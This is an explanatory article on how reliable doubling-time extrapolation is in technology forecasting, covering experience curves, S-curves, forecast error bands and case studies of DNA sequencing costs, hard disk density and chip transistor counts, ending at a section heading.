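# Limits of doubling-time extrapolation in technology forecasting, from chips and solar cells to AI agents

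## Doubling times, experience curves and regime change

Doubling-time extrapolation forecasts a technology's progress from its past pace. A forecaster works out how long some measure, such as the number of transistors on a chip or the price of a solar panel, took to double or halve in the past, and assumes that it will keep changing at the same pace. The method needs no theory of why the technology improves, which makes it easy to use but also means that the forecast holds only while whatever produced the old trend keeps working as before. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to AI agents for METR, a research non-profit that evaluates AI systems. It measured the length of the tasks that an agent can complete by the time people typically need for them. This trend matters to people because the long tasks include AI research, and *AI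 R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's newer measurements as evidence on whether AI will speed up its own development.

### Constant growth and the straight line

A quantity grows exponentially when it rises by the same percentage in every equal stretch of time. If Q₀ is the starting value and g the continuous growth rate, the value after time t is

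Q(t) = Q₀ · e^(gt)

Taking logarithms of both sides gives ln Q(t) = ln Q₀ + gt, a straight line with slope g. Real data never fall exactly on a line, so forecasters usually fit the one that minimizes the sum of squared errors. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, write this log-linear fit as y = y₀ + μt + e, where y is the logarithm of a cost, μ is the slope and e is the noise. When the cost is falling, the slope is negative and the doubling time is replaced by a halving time.

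A quantity that grows as e^(gt) doubles in a time of ln 2 / g, or roughly 0.69 divided by the growth rate g. A quantity that doubles every d months grows by a factor of 2^(12/d) in a year, so doubling every 7 months means growing by a factor of about 3.3 a year. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of 4 months for AI agents, which is a factor of 8 a year.

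Small differences in doubling time compound into large differences in growth. Over five years, a quantity that doubles every 7 months grows about 380-fold, and one that doubles every 4 months grows almost 33,000-fold. Even rounding changes the result. METR (2026) estimated the long-run doubling time for AI agents at 196 days and rounded it to 7 months, but it is closer to six and a half, which makes the five-year factor about 640.

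Technologies improve at very different rates, and some show no trend at all. Farmer and Lafond point out that the inflation-adjusted price of coal has fluctuated within a factor of about three over 150 years, with no lasting rise or fall, while the cost of nuclear electricity in the United States generally rose. For technologies that did improve steadily, Lienhard (1979), in *The Rate of Technological Improvement before and after the 1830s*, measured the factor of improvement over thirty years, which Lienhard took as the working life of an inventor. The corresponding doubling times range from three years to more than thirty.

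| Measure in Lienhard's data | Approximate period of the trend | Gain in 30 years | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top speed of land transport | 1784–1965 | 1.86-fold | 34 years |
| Accuracy of mechanical clocks | 1400–1920s | 1.96-fold | 31 years |
| Thermal efficiency of steam plants | 1718–1850 | 2.5-fold | 23 years |
| Speed of flight | late 1800s–1960s | 10-fold | 9 years |
| Coldness reached in laboratories | 1860–1933 | 21.5-fold | 7 years |
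| Height reached by liquid-fuelled rockets | 1932–1957 | 807-fold | 3 years |

### Time or cumulative production

All of these trends are plotted against calendar time. Forecasting researchers call any steady exponential improvement over time Moore's law, after Gordon Moore's observation about the number of components on a chip. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) remark in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* that this law, taken literally, makes progress inexorable. Improvement would depend only on the date, not on anything a company or government might do.

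Theodore Wright's 1936 study of airplane manufacture suggested a different horizontal axis. Under Wright's law, or the experience curve, unit cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles, cumulative production being the number of units ever made. The usual explanation is learning by doing. With C for unit cost and X for cumulative production, the law is a straight line between two logarithms:

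ln C = a + ω ln X

If ω is −0.32, for instance, each doubling of X multiplies the cost by 2^(−0.32), or 0.80, a fall of 20%.

Now let cumulative production itself grow exponentially at rate r, so that ln X = ln X₀ + rt. Substituting this into Wright's law gives

ln C = (a + ω ln X₀) + ωrt

The bracket is a constant, so the logarithm of cost is a straight line in time with slope μ = ωr, which is Moore's law. A technology that obeys Wright's law perfectly will therefore also obey Moore's law if its production grows at a constant percentage rate. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) credits this observation to Sahal (1979).

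Nagy and colleagues collected cost and production data for 62 technologies and found that cumulative production grew roughly exponentially in almost every case. The rate at which costs fell over time closely matched the growth rate of production multiplied by the experience-curve exponent. Moore's law, which relates cost to time, and Wright's law, which relates cost to cumulative production, forecast about equally well. Telling them apart would require technologies whose production growth varies a lot, but Lafond and colleagues note that production mostly follows a fairly smooth path.

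The choice between Wright's law and a trend over time matters once production growth changes. Suppose cost falls 20% with each doubling of cumulative production, which takes two years. Cost then halves after just over three doublings, or about 6.2 years, and both laws fit. If demand weakens and cumulative production takes four years to double, Wright's law implies a halving time of 12.4 years, while extending the old time trend still gives 6.2.

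Whether to forecast costs from cumulative production or from time depends on whether experience really causes costs to fall, and the evidence on that is mixed. Cheaper products sell in larger numbers, so lower costs may cause some of the growth in production. Lafond and colleagues also cite work by Funk and Magee on technologies that improved substantially before much production had accumulated, which Wright's law does not easily explain. They conclude that the time trend is more convenient and just as good for forecasting under business as usual. Only Wright's law can be used to predict how a policy such as a subsidy would affect prices, and only if experience does cause costs to fall.

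### S-curves, single and stacked

Neither straight line has a ceiling, and most real processes have one somewhere. The review *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024) therefore lists a third family of curves beside exponentials and experience curves: S-curves, which grow almost exponentially at first, then slow and level off. The logistic curve is one of the two most common in forecasting, along with the Gompertz curve. Its formula is

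Q(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t−τ)))

where K is the ceiling, τ the date at which the quantity reaches half of it, and r the initial growth rate. Long before τ the exponential term in the denominator dwarfs the 1, and the formula reduces to K · e^(r(t−τ)), an ordinary exponential. At any moment the growth rate is r(1 − Q/K). A technology at 1% of its ceiling thus grows at 99% of its initial rate, and one at 10% of its ceiling still grows at 90% of it. Only at the halfway point has the rate fallen by half. Anyone who does not know K in advance gets little warning from the early part of the curve.

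A long exponential can also consist of several S-curves in a row. One method improves quickly, then slows as it approaches its ceiling, and another method with a higher ceiling takes over. Suppose a new method arrives every nine years, each with a ceiling ten times as high as the last. Over a few years the record looks like a staircase, but over half a century it looks like a straight line on a logarithmic scale, with a doubling time of 9 × log₁₀ 2, or 2.7 years. That doubling time depends on how often new methods arrive and how much higher each ceiling is, not on how fast any single method improves. A forecaster who extends the line is therefore relying on methods that may not have been invented yet.

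Burg and Ausubel (2021), in *Moore’s Law revisited through Intel chip density*, found a staircase of this kind in computer chips. They took the densest chip Fairchild or Intel offered each year from 1959 to 2013 and fitted six successive logistic curves to transistors per square millimetre. In each wave, density rose at least tenfold within about six years, then barely moved for three years or more. The six curves fitted better than an exponential with a single change of rate, even on a score that penalizes extra parameters. But the search procedure favoured plateaus, and six logistic curves need eighteen parameters for at most 55 yearly points, so the general pattern is probably more trustworthy than the exact number of waves.

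The official airspeed record is an example of a growth trend that ended. Piston-engined propeller aircraft took it to 469 miles per hour in 1939. A jet reached 606 in 1945, a supersonic jet 1,132 in 1956, and the Lockheed SR-71 2,193 in July 1976. The blog Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* treats this history as three or four generations of technology, each of which improved until it neared its limits and gave way to a better one. At Lienhard's rate of tenfold in thirty years, the record should have been near 22,000 miles per hour by 2006, faster than a spacecraft in low orbit, but no faster generation followed and the record is still 2,193.

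Physics alone does not explain why speeds stopped rising, since in 1967 the X-15, an air-launched rocket plane, had already flown at more than twice the SR-71's speed. Lienhard, writing three years after the SR-71's flight, thought people had little reason left to go faster, because starting, stopping and turning now determined how quickly they could get from one place to another.

### Four ways a trend can break

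A regime change is a lasting change in the process that generates a trend, after which the previously estimated growth rate no longer applies. A single bad year or a price spike that later reverses does not qualify. Forecasters have long known that their method assumes no such change will occur. Hetman, in *Methods of Technological Forecasting* (1977), a survey for NATO's aerospace research advisory group, called it "a serious limitation" that projection assumes the structural framework of the past will continue practically unchanged. Farmer and Lafond are less concerned. They found several clear breaks among the 53 technologies they studied, but judged them too small and too rare to make forecasting useless.

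A break in a trend can speed it up as well as slow it down. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in flight airspeed records* finds that the record rose by an average of 16 miles per hour each year until the mid-1950s, and by 129 miles per hour each year from then until 1965. Much of that jump arises because steady percentage growth adds more miles per hour each year as speeds rise. The doubling time changed less sharply, falling from roughly ten years to a little over seven. This acceleration came only two decades before the last record.

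A trend can break when the technology reaches a physical or economic limit. Steam plants are the clearest physical case. Their thermal efficiency, the share of the fuel's energy that comes out as useful work, rose 2.5-fold every thirty years until about 1850. If extended, Lienhard's trend line would pass 100% around 1911. Actual efficiency in the 1900s and early 1910s was about 25 to 27%, limited by materials and the second law of thermodynamics. The limit on the airspeed record looks at least partly economic, because faster aircraft were possible but nobody had enough reason to pay for them.

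A trend can also break because one of its inputs starts growing at a different rate. This happened in the worked example of weakening demand, where the halving time doubled even though manufacturers learned just as much from each doubling of production as before. A high but level supply of an input is not enough to sustain the trend. If a factory makes the same number of units every year, its cumulative production after the first year takes one year to double, then two, then four, so under Wright's law each equal percentage cut in cost takes twice as long as the last. Growth in research money and skilled labour can matter in the same way. A surge in any of these inputs produces an unusually short doubling time that lasts only as long as the surge.

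New methods break trends too, often upward. The accuracy of mechanical clocks doubled about every 31 years for some five centuries, until electrical and atomic clocks brought enormous gains after the 1920s. Lienhard counted the new clocks as replacements for the mechanical clock, not improvements to it, so the line for mechanical clocks ends there. A forecaster interested in timekeeping in general would see a sharp upward break in the same history. But when a trend already consists of stacked S-curves, new methods are part of the regime, and the trend breaks when the next one fails to appear.

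Finally, a measure can stop tracking what it stood for, even while the plotted line stays straight. Nagy and colleagues used the cost of one "unit" for every technology in their data, and warned that the nature of a unit may change, since a transistor inside a modern chip can perform quite differently from the separate component of earlier decades. Burg and Ausubel found a related problem in the number of transistors per chip, which people often read as a measure of miniaturization. In the later of their two periods, this number doubled every 25 months, but chip area also doubled every 8.3 years. Density is the number of transistors divided by the area, so its growth rate is the difference between the two growth rates, and it doubled only about every 33 months. Burg and Ausubel's direct measurement of density gave the same result.

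## How a doubling time is fitted, and how far the forecast can miss

A forecast can miss badly even when the trend has not broken, because forecasters estimate the growth rate from a limited number of past years and cannot predict future shocks. To tell whether a trend has broken, they first need to know how large a miss to expect if it hasn't. Farmer and Lafond derived the expected size of such misses from a simple statistical model and tested the result on the cost histories of 53 technologies.

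### A random walk with drift

A log-linear fit treats each departure from the line as temporary. If a product costs 20% more this year than the line implies, the fit still puts next year's cost back on the line. Farmer and Lafond treat such shocks as permanent. In their model the logarithm of cost, y, changes every year by a constant amount plus a random shock:

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ

The drift μ is negative when the cost is falling. The shocks n come from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation K, the volatility. Statisticians call this model a random walk with drift. Each forecast starts from the latest cost, so if a product costs 20% more than expected this year, the forecast for every later year also rises by 20%.

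The forecaster estimates the two parameters from the last m yearly changes in y. The estimated drift is the average of these changes. This equals the total change in y over those m years, divided by m, so it depends only on the latest value of y and the value m years earlier. The estimated volatility is the standard deviation of the same changes. To forecast y h years ahead, the forecaster adds h times the estimated drift to its latest value.

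Two things can go wrong with it. Each future year brings a new shock with variance K², and over h years these accumulate to hK². The estimated drift is also off, because an average of m noisy changes has a variance of K²/m. The forecaster multiplies that error by h, which multiplies its variance by h². Adding the two parts gives

variance of the error = K²(h + h²/m)

The first term would remain even with an infinitely long historical record. The second comes from having a short record, and it is larger than the first when h exceeds m. So when a forecast extends further ahead than the data go back, the main risk is error in the estimated growth rate.

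K is also an estimate, and a few calm years can make it too small. Farmer and Lafond allow for this by using Student's t distribution, which has fatter tails than the normal distribution when m is small.

Their last refinement concerns shocks that come in runs. In most of their series, a year of unusually fast progress tends to precede another one. They capture this autocorrelation by letting a fraction θ of each shock carry over into the following year:

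yₜ − yₜ₋₁ = μ + vₜ + θvₜ₋₁

Shocks that come in runs cancel out less, so both parts of the error grow. For long records and distant horizons, Lafond and colleagues approximate this by multiplying the variance by (1 + θ)²/(1 + θ²). For θ = 0.63, the value that best matched Farmer and Lafond's forecast errors, the multiplier is 1.9.

### A worked example

Suppose a forecaster has ten yearly changes (m = 10), a volatility K of 0.15, and wants the cost five years from now. The bracket in the formula is 5 + 25/10 = 7.5. Multiplying by K² = 0.0225 gives a variance of 0.169 and a standard deviation of 0.41. Because these figures are in natural logarithms, a miss of one standard deviation puts the cost at about 1.5 times the forecast (e^0.41) or two-thirds of it. When m is 10, a 95% band extends 2.26 standard deviations on each side, which is a factor of 2.5 in either direction.

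With θ = 0.63, Farmer and Lafond's full formula raises the standard deviation to 0.53 and widens the band to a factor of 3.3. The table extends the example to other horizons. Each entry is the factor by which the cost may lie above or below the forecast.

| Years ahead | One standard deviation, independent shocks | 95% band, independent shocks | One standard deviation, θ = 0.63 | 95% band, θ = 0.63 |
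|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 1.7 | 3.3 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 4.6 | 2.4 | 7.5 |
| 20 | 3.2 | 14 | 4.7 | 34 |

These bands are wide compared with most technologies' progress. If the cost in the example has been falling at a continuous rate of 10% a year, the central forecast for year five is 61% of today's cost. The wider band runs from 18% to 200% of today's cost, so the cost could be higher in five years even if the underlying trend is still downward.

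By the same arithmetic, a decline of 10% a year gives a halving time of 6.9 years. But even with independent shocks, the estimated rate has a standard error of K/√m, or 0.047. Raising or lowering the rate by one standard error changes the halving time to 4.7 or 13 years, respectively.

Technologies that improve faster are also harder to forecast. In their data, Farmer and Lafond found that volatility rises with the rate of improvement, roughly as K = 0.02 + 0.76 times that rate. They know of no prior reason to expect this, but suggest that technologies may offer investors a trade-off between risk and return. For a cost that halves every year, the relation implies a volatility of about 0.55. With ten years of data and independent shocks, a one-standard-deviation miss after five years is a factor of 4.5. The forecast is a 32-fold fall, so the cost will almost certainly drop, but the fall could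 easily be 7-fold or 140-fold.

### Forecasting the past

Farmer and Lafond tested all this with hindcasts. For each technology, they started from every year with enough earlier data, estimated the drift and volatility from the latest five changes, and forecast the cost in each later year, up to twenty years ahead. They then compared these 6,391 forecasts with the actual costs.

A 30% forecast error is ordinary for memory chips but enormous for milk, so raw errors can't be compared across technologies. Farmer and Lafond divided each error by the technology's estimated volatility and by the growth in error that the formula predicts for that horizon. If the model is right, the rescaled errors should follow the same t distribution for every technology and horizon. They can then be pooled, which matters because most of the series have only 10 to 25 yearly values, too few to test the model on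 each technology separately.

Many of the forecasts overlap, so their errors are far from independent. To account for this, Farmer and Lafond simulated thousands of data sets with the same number of technologies and years, ran the same hindcasts on them, and checked whether the real errors looked like the simulated ones.

The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts. But when shocks were assumed to be independent, the predicted squared errors were about half the actual ones, and the test firmly rejected that version. With θ = 0.63, the predictions matched at nearly all twenty horizons, and the pooled distribution passed the test. Farmer and Lafond chose 0.63 because it matched the errors, so the agreement in overall size is unsurprising. Better evidence is that a single value worked across so many horizons and also gave roughly the right shape of distribution.

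That value of θ is suspiciously high, though. When Farmer and Lafond estimated θ directly from the cost series, the average was only about 0.25, and the test rejected 0.25 for the pooled errors. Something besides runs of shocks seems to have enlarged the forecast errors. Drifts that changed over time would have this effect. Lafond and colleagues found the same problem in their own data and took it as a sign that the model was misspecified or its parameters unstable. Farmer and Lafond likewise say they cannot tell whether their model is well specified.

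Forecasts improved as the window of past data grew from four years to sixteen, which suggests that discarding old data usually makes them less accurate. Beyond about eleven years ahead, costs tended to exceed the forecast, meaning that progress was slightly slower than the past had implied. This bias is less certain than the other results because few of the series are long enough to test such horizons.

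### Does knowing production help?

Lafond and colleagues put Wright's law through the same procedure. They kept 51 of the 53 technologies, dropping DNA sequencing, for which they had no production data, and electric ranges, whose production had not grown. In their version, the yearly change in log cost is ω times the yearly change in log cumulative production, plus a shock. For independent shocks with standard deviation σ, the variance of the error becomes

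σ²(h + (h²/m) · r_f² / (r_p² + s²))

where r_p is the average past growth rate of cumulative production, s is the standard deviation of that growth rate, and r_f is its average future growth rate. If production grows at the same steady rate before and after the forecast, the fraction equals 1 and the formula is the one for Moore's law again.

The fraction shows when the two laws differ. Erratic past production (a large s) makes the forecast more accurate, because a forecaster learns more about the effect of production from years in which it varied. If a boom then makes cumulative production grow twice as fast as before, the second term quadruples, and Wright's law predicts a steeper fall in cost with a wider margin of error.

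Production would have to be very erratic for this to matter, because adding up many years smooths out the swings. If annual production grows about 10% a year with random swings of 10%, cumulative production swings by only about 2%. Lafond and colleagues found that forecasts from the two laws usually missed in the same direction and by a similar amount. Wright's law did slightly better at the longest horizons, where they had few forecasts.

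This near-tie favours the time trend more than it appears to, because Lafond and colleagues used actual future production in their hindcasts for Wright's law. A real forecaster would have to predict production too, which would add to the forecast error.

Nagy and colleagues had earlier compared several rival laws, fitting regression lines to all the data available at each date, and also found a near-tie. Their comparison produced 37,745 forecast errors. Whichever law they used, the square root of the logarithmic error started at 0.16 to 0.19 and rose by about 0.025 for each additional year ahead. Squaring it and converting from base-10 logarithms gives a typical miss of about 1.5-fold after ten years and 3-fold after twenty.

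Forecast errors varied about ten times as much from one technology to another as from one law to another, with beer and aluminium among the easiest to forecast. Extra parameters did not improve the forecasts. A formula that combined time with cumulative production fitted the past well but forecast so erratically that Nagy and colleagues removed it from the comparison. Another, which combined annual with cumulative production, did worse than Wright's law at long horizons, and they attributed this to its extra parameter.

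### Which technologies get into the data

These error rates come from technologies that somebody had reason to track. To enter the Nagy data set, a technology needed at least ten consecutive years of cost and production figures for a unit whose function stayed the same, which excluded any product that failed after six years. Much of the data also comes from earlier studies of experience curves, which were more likely to cover products that followed such a curve. Lafond and colleagues acknowledge that their sample probably has "a strong sample bias".

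Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13, including crude oil, corn, gas pipelines and nuclear electricity, because their costs had not fallen significantly over the whole period. A forecaster at the start of any of these series could not have known that it would be dropped. The filter tends to remove technologies whose costs fell at first and later stalled or reversed, which are the kind of cases where extrapolation fails.

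It is hard to tell how much this selection makes the method look better than it is. Some of the rejected commodities never had much of a trend, and a random walk with little drift may describe them quite well. Farmer and Lafond found that their results held when they removed half of the technologies at random. But all the technologies in this check had already passed the selection, so it cannot show how including the missing ones would have changed the results.

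The sample is also narrow, since about three-quarters of the 53 technologies are chemicals, plastics or metals. Many of the chemical series come from a book that the Boston Consulting Group published in 1972, so they stop just before the 1973 oil shock raised the price of their raw materials.

Technologies with longer data series contribute more hindcasts, so they count more in the average. American milk, with 79 years of data and hardly any volatility, accounts for 1,270 of the 6,391 hindcasts, or one in five. DNA sequencing, which had the sharpest break in the collection, accounts for 28. Farmer and Lafond report that giving each technology equal weight did not change the results qualitatively. Even so, a good average fit over this sample is weak evidence that forecasts will be accurate for a technology in the middle of a break.

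### When the rate itself changes

Both terms of the error formula assume a constant drift. If the true drift changes by δ on the day of the forecast, this adds an error of δh that the formula omits. The fitted θ absorbs some of the effect of such changes, because the pooled errors include the changes in drift that occurred in the 53 series. The resulting band is therefore somewhat too wide for a technology whose drift stays constant and may be much too narrow for one whose drift changes.

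Small breaks in the trend are hard to detect with such a band. In the worked example, with θ = 0.63, the drift would have to shift by 0.24 a year before the cost left the 95% band in year five. The technology could go from getting 10% cheaper every year to getting 15% more expensive, and its cost would still be inside the band. Breaks are easiest to detect where the earlier trend was smooth.

### DNA sequencing: a break in each direction

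Since 2001, the US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI) has recorded the cost of sequencing a human-sized genome at the centres it funds. The figures up to October 2007 are for Sanger sequencing machines, in which each glass capillary reads one fragment of DNA at a time. From January 2008 they are for second-generation machines, which read enormous numbers of fragments in parallel.

While Sanger sequencing was in use, the cost of sequencing a human genome fell from about $95 million in September 2001 to $7.1 million in October 2007. The six yearly changes give a drift of −0.43, or a halving time of 19 months, and a volatility of only 0.18. The table shows the forecast those six changes would have given in October 2007, using Farmer and Lafond's correction for runs. Costs are in current dollars.

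| Date | Forecast | 95% band | Cost recorded by NHGRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2008 | $4.6 million | $2.8 million to $7.6 million | $343,000 |
| October 2011 | $1.3 million | $280,000 to $5.8 million | $7,700 |
| October 2013 | $540,000 | $67,000 to $4.3 million | $5,100 |
| May 2022 | $13,000 | $180 to $1 million | $525 |

Within a year, the cost was far outside the band. In October 2008 a genome cost less than a thirteenth of the forecast, while the band covered errors only up to a factor of 1.6. Farmer and Lafond warn that their formula is only approximate for records this short, but no reasonable correction could account for a miss this large. By 2022 the cost was inside the band again, because a band based on only six years of data is very wide at fifteen years ahead, running from the price of a pair of shoes to the price of a house. The forecast itself was still 25 times too high.

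NHGRI changed what it measured as the machines changed. NHGRI's *Cost Categories* explains that the later figures are for re-sequencing, which uses an existing human genome as a guide for assembling the new one and is easier than assembling a genome from scratch. But NHGRI also assumed that the machines with the shortest reads had to cover each genome 30 times, compared with six times for Sanger machines, which raised the later figures. On that assumption, the cost of a raw base fell by a factor up to five times larger than the cost of a genome did. The change in what was measured makes the size of the break less certain, but it doesn't cast doubt on whether the break happened.

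The cost halved about every five months between October 2007 and October 2011, but only every 33 months from then until May 2022, which is slower than in the Sanger years. Anyone who expected the new machines to make the trend permanently faster would have made a large error in the opposite direction. A forecaster in October 2011 who used the latest five changes, as Farmer and Lafond did in their hindcasts, would have predicted a $24 genome by October 2015, when the actual cost was about $1,200.

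By then, the formula would at least have shown that the forecast was very uncertain. The 2008 jump had raised the estimated volatility from 0.18 to 1.0, so the 95% band for 2015, much too narrow before the jump, was now too wide to be useful. It ran from $0.002 to $300,000. Farmer and Lafond's own estimates for sequencing, a drift of −0.84 and a volatility of 0.83, don't describe either period because they average over the years before and after the jump.

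The official series ends in May 2022, according to DataHub's *Genome Sequencing Costs*. Later prices cover fewer expenses. *Sequencing Costs*, an online guide for people who train models on biological data, estimates that most advanced machines could sequence a billion bases for $3 in August 2025. Covering a genome of three billion bases 30 times would then cost about $270. This excludes sample preparation, while NHGRI's figures include labour, administration and a share of the price of the machines. Complete Genomics' *The Race to Affordable Next-Generation Sequencing Costs* similarly notes that the "$1,000 genome" figure covered only the chemicals.

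### Hard disks: the forecast for 2020

Kryder's law, named after the engineer Mark Kryder, describes the decades-long growth in the number of bits that fit on a square inch of hard disk. Scientific American's *Kryder's Law* puts the density at 2,000 bits in 1956 and 100 billion about half a century later, an average growth of a little over 40% a year.

The growth rate of disk storage density was never constant. APS News' *Researchers Explore Alternatives for Future Data Storage* (1995) reported growth of about 60% a year and Kryder's estimate that, at this pace, disks could hold 10 billion bits per square inch by 2001. Products in December 2001 held about 33 billion, more than three times that estimate, according to Kryder's *Future Magnetic Recording Technologies* (2002). Growth then slowed to perhaps 35% a year in the early 2000s.

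The best-known extrapolation came at the end of that decade, when Kryder and Kim (2009), in *After Hard Drives*, examined whether any new kind of memory could displace hard disks by 2020. For comparison, they assumed that disk density would keep growing by about 40% a year, well below the pace of the 1990s. Anderson (2009), in *Hard Drive Directions*, a presentation from the disk maker Seagate, used the same rate. At that rate, a drive with two 2.5-inch disks would hold about 40 terabytes in 2020 and cost about $40.

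Five years later, The Register (2014) reported that most 2.5-inch drives held 500 gigabytes per disk and the best held 667, while the forecast required 20 terabytes per disk by 2020. Getting there from 500 gigabytes would have taken growth of 85% a year. Growth of 40% a year for eleven years is a 40-fold increase, so the forecast implies that two such disks held about one terabyte in 2009, which is what ordinary drives held in 2014. Either density had hardly grown in five years or the forecast had started from too high a level, and probably both were partly true. In 2020, two-disk drives of this size held about 2 terabytes, a twentieth of the forecast.

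The slowdown had a physical cause that engineers had foreseen. A disk stores each bit in a patch of magnetic grains, and the signal becomes noisier when a patch contains fewer grains. Smaller bits therefore need smaller grains. But Kryder explained in 2002 that heat can flip the magnetization of grains that are too small, causing data loss.

Anderson expected the recording method of the time to reach its limit at 0.5 to 1 trillion bits per square inch. Going further would require a new method, such as heating each spot with a laser while writing to it. The 40% forecast depended on a new method arriving on time, as forecasts of stacked S-curves do. But laser-assisted recording was late, and Grochowski and Goglia (2016), in *The Magnetic Hard Disk Drive*, still listed it as under development. They put recent density growth at about 13% a year and expected 10 to 20% until 2020.

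*The medium term prospects for long term* (2016) dates the slowdown in falling disk prices to 2010, before the floods in Thailand disrupted disk production, so a temporary shortage can't fully explain it. By 2014, a byte of disk storage cost over seven times what it would have if the old trend had continued from 2010.

A band fitted to Farmer and Lafond's hard-disk series can stand in for one fitted beforehand, since the series' published sources date from 2009 or earlier. Its twenty yearly values give a drift of −0.58 (a fall of 44% a year) and a volatility of 0.32. Four years ahead, the 95% band extends a factor of 6.8 above and below the central forecast with the correction for runs, and a factor of 4.4 without it. The 2014 price was outside the band in both cases, but only just with the correction.

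The 20-fold shortfall in capacity is harder to judge. It falls well within the corrected band for prices, which reaches a factor of 43 eleven years ahead. But prices also fluctuate with demand and profit margins, so they are probably more volatile than density. If the volatility of density was below about 0.25, the shortfall was outside a 95% band. Either way, it would have disrupted the budget of an archive that had planned on 40-terabyte drives.

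The slowdown lasted, and *Future of Tape*, an IBM presentation (Lantz, 2024), still described hard disk progress as stagnant. But Kryder and Kim's conclusion that solid-state memory would struggle to match hard disks on cost per terabyte held up better than the forecast they based it on. In 2016, hard disks were still the cheapest option and held 80% of all stored bytes, according to Grochowski and Goglia.

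## Semiconductors: one trend that split into several

Computer chips are a more complicated case than hard disks, which fell behind on one measure. For decades, chips improved on several measures together: they held more transistors, ran faster, used less energy per operation and cost less per transistor. People called all of these improvements Moore's law. In the mid-2000s these measures began improving at different rates, so whether Moore's law has held since then depends on the measure.

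### Moore's line of 1965

An integrated circuit is a set of transistors and other components made together on one piece of silicon. Moore (1965), in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, asked how many components a manufacturer should put on each piece. Even a simple circuit needs a package and some silicon, so doubling the number of components in a small circuit nearly halves the cost of each. But larger circuits are more likely to contain a defect, and beyond a certain size, the failed chips cost more than the extra components save.

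A simple model shows how this produces a best size. Suppose a chip costs C to make whether or not it works, and the share of working chips falls as e^(−n/n₀) when the chip has n components. Then

cost per working component = C · e^(n/n₀) / n

The cost per component is lowest when a chip has n₀ components. If n₀ is 50, each component costs 21% more on a chip with 25 components and 36% more on a chip with 100. Halving the defect rate per component doubles n₀ and halves the lowest cost per component.

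In 1965, Moore estimated that the cost per component was lowest on chips with about 50 components. He expected this number to reach about 1,000 by 1970, with each component costing a tenth as much, so the whole chip would cost only twice as much. The number had been doubling roughly every year, and he saw no reason for that to change for at least ten years, which gave 65,000 components by 1975.

Moore based this rate on only five data points, from 1959 to 1964, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*. By Farmer and Lafond's formula, about 70% of the expected squared error in an eleven-year forecast from so few points comes from error in the estimated growth rate. But Moore also checked that a chip with 65,000 components was physically possible. The manufacturing precision of 1965 already allowed 250,000 components per square inch, so 65,000 would fit on about a quarter of a square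 inch. He also knew of no fundamental obstacle to making nearly every chip work.

### The revision of 1975

Ten years later Moore, by then at Intel, changed the forecast. In *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, Moore (1975) reported that the number of components had indeed roughly doubled every year, and attributed the growth since 1959 to three sources.

| Source of growth, 1959–1975 | Factor | Doublings | Moore's outlook in 1975 |
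|---|---|---|---|
| Larger chips | 20 | 4.3 | Continues as before |
| Finer lines | 32 | 5.0 | Continues as before |
| "Cleverness" in circuits and devices | about 100 | 6.6 | At most another factor of 4 |
| All three | about 65,000 | 16 | Slows |

"Cleverness" mostly meant wasting less of the chip's surface on isolation and wiring. The newest memory chips wasted so little area that this source of growth, the largest of the three, was nearly used up. The other two alone would have multiplied the number of components by 640 in sixteen years, a doubling every 21 months. Moore suggested that by the end of the decade the number would be doubling every two years.

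That revision held up well. *Microprocessors for the New Millennium*, a conference talk by an Intel executive (Gelsinger, 2001), gives a doubling time of 1.96 years for the number of transistors on Intel's leading microprocessors, from the first one to the Pentium 4. Over 25 years, doubling every two years multiplies the number about 5,800-fold, whereas the old annual doubling would have multiplied it 33 million-fold. Moore predicted the slowdown by asking where the growth had come from and which source was about to run out, since the shape of the curve in 1975 gave no sign of it.

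Moore also changed the quantity he plotted. In 1965 he counted the components on the chip with the lowest cost per component, and in 1975 he counted those on the most complex chips on sale. The later definition leaves out cost, so a manufacturer can satisfy it with a very large, expensive chip.

### A forecast that became a target

In the late 1980s the industry began to plan around the trend. SEMATECH, a consortium of American chip makers, drew up the first semiconductor roadmaps in 1987, according to the National Academies' *Productivity and Cyclicality in Semiconductors* (2004). National roadmaps followed in 1992, 1994 and 1997, each looking 15 years ahead. ITRS (2001), the international roadmap that succeeded them, says they gave researchers "clear targets".

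Chip makers need such targets because they depend on one another's suppliers. A machine that prints finer lines is of little use until other firms have matching masks, chemicals and measuring instruments. IEEE Spectrum's *What Kind of Thing Is Moore’s Law?* contrasts two views of the law's pace. The writer Kevin Kelly holds that it is inherent in the materials of microelectronics, while the historian David Brock compares it to a law that the industry's leading institutions agreed to maintain because it helped them coordinate. *Establishing Moore’s Law* (Mollick, 2006) takes a view similar to Brock's and describes the law as a self-fulfilling prophecy. Moore came round to the term once the law "almost drove the semiconductor industry rather than just recording its progress", as he is quoted in Bits&Chips' *Gordon Moore (1929-2023) saw the future*.

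If Brock is even partly right, the straight line is weaker evidence than it looks. Firms that have all planned for a doubling every two years will spend more when the next doubling turns out to be hard, so the difficulty shows up in their budgets while the line stays straight. Forecasters also cannot assume that a technology without such coordination will progress as regularly.

Planning doesn't explain everything, though, because the industry did not simply follow its plans. *ITRS-2001 Overview* (Kahng, 2002), a set of slides by one of the roadmap's organizers, shows that the 1994 roadmap forecast line widths shrinking to 0.7 times their previous size every three years, but firms did it every two. Shrinking both dimensions by that factor halves the area, so over a decade density grew about 32-fold instead of tenfold. The 2001 edition again forecast that memory chips would return to a three-year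 cycle, to which Kahng added, "but….so we have said before".

Kahng also listed a tension between "requirement" and "prediction", and explained that a "red brick" was a requirement with no known solution. A missed roadmap figure may therefore mean that the planners misjudged the technology, or only that they set an ambitious target.

### Why smaller transistors ran faster on the same power

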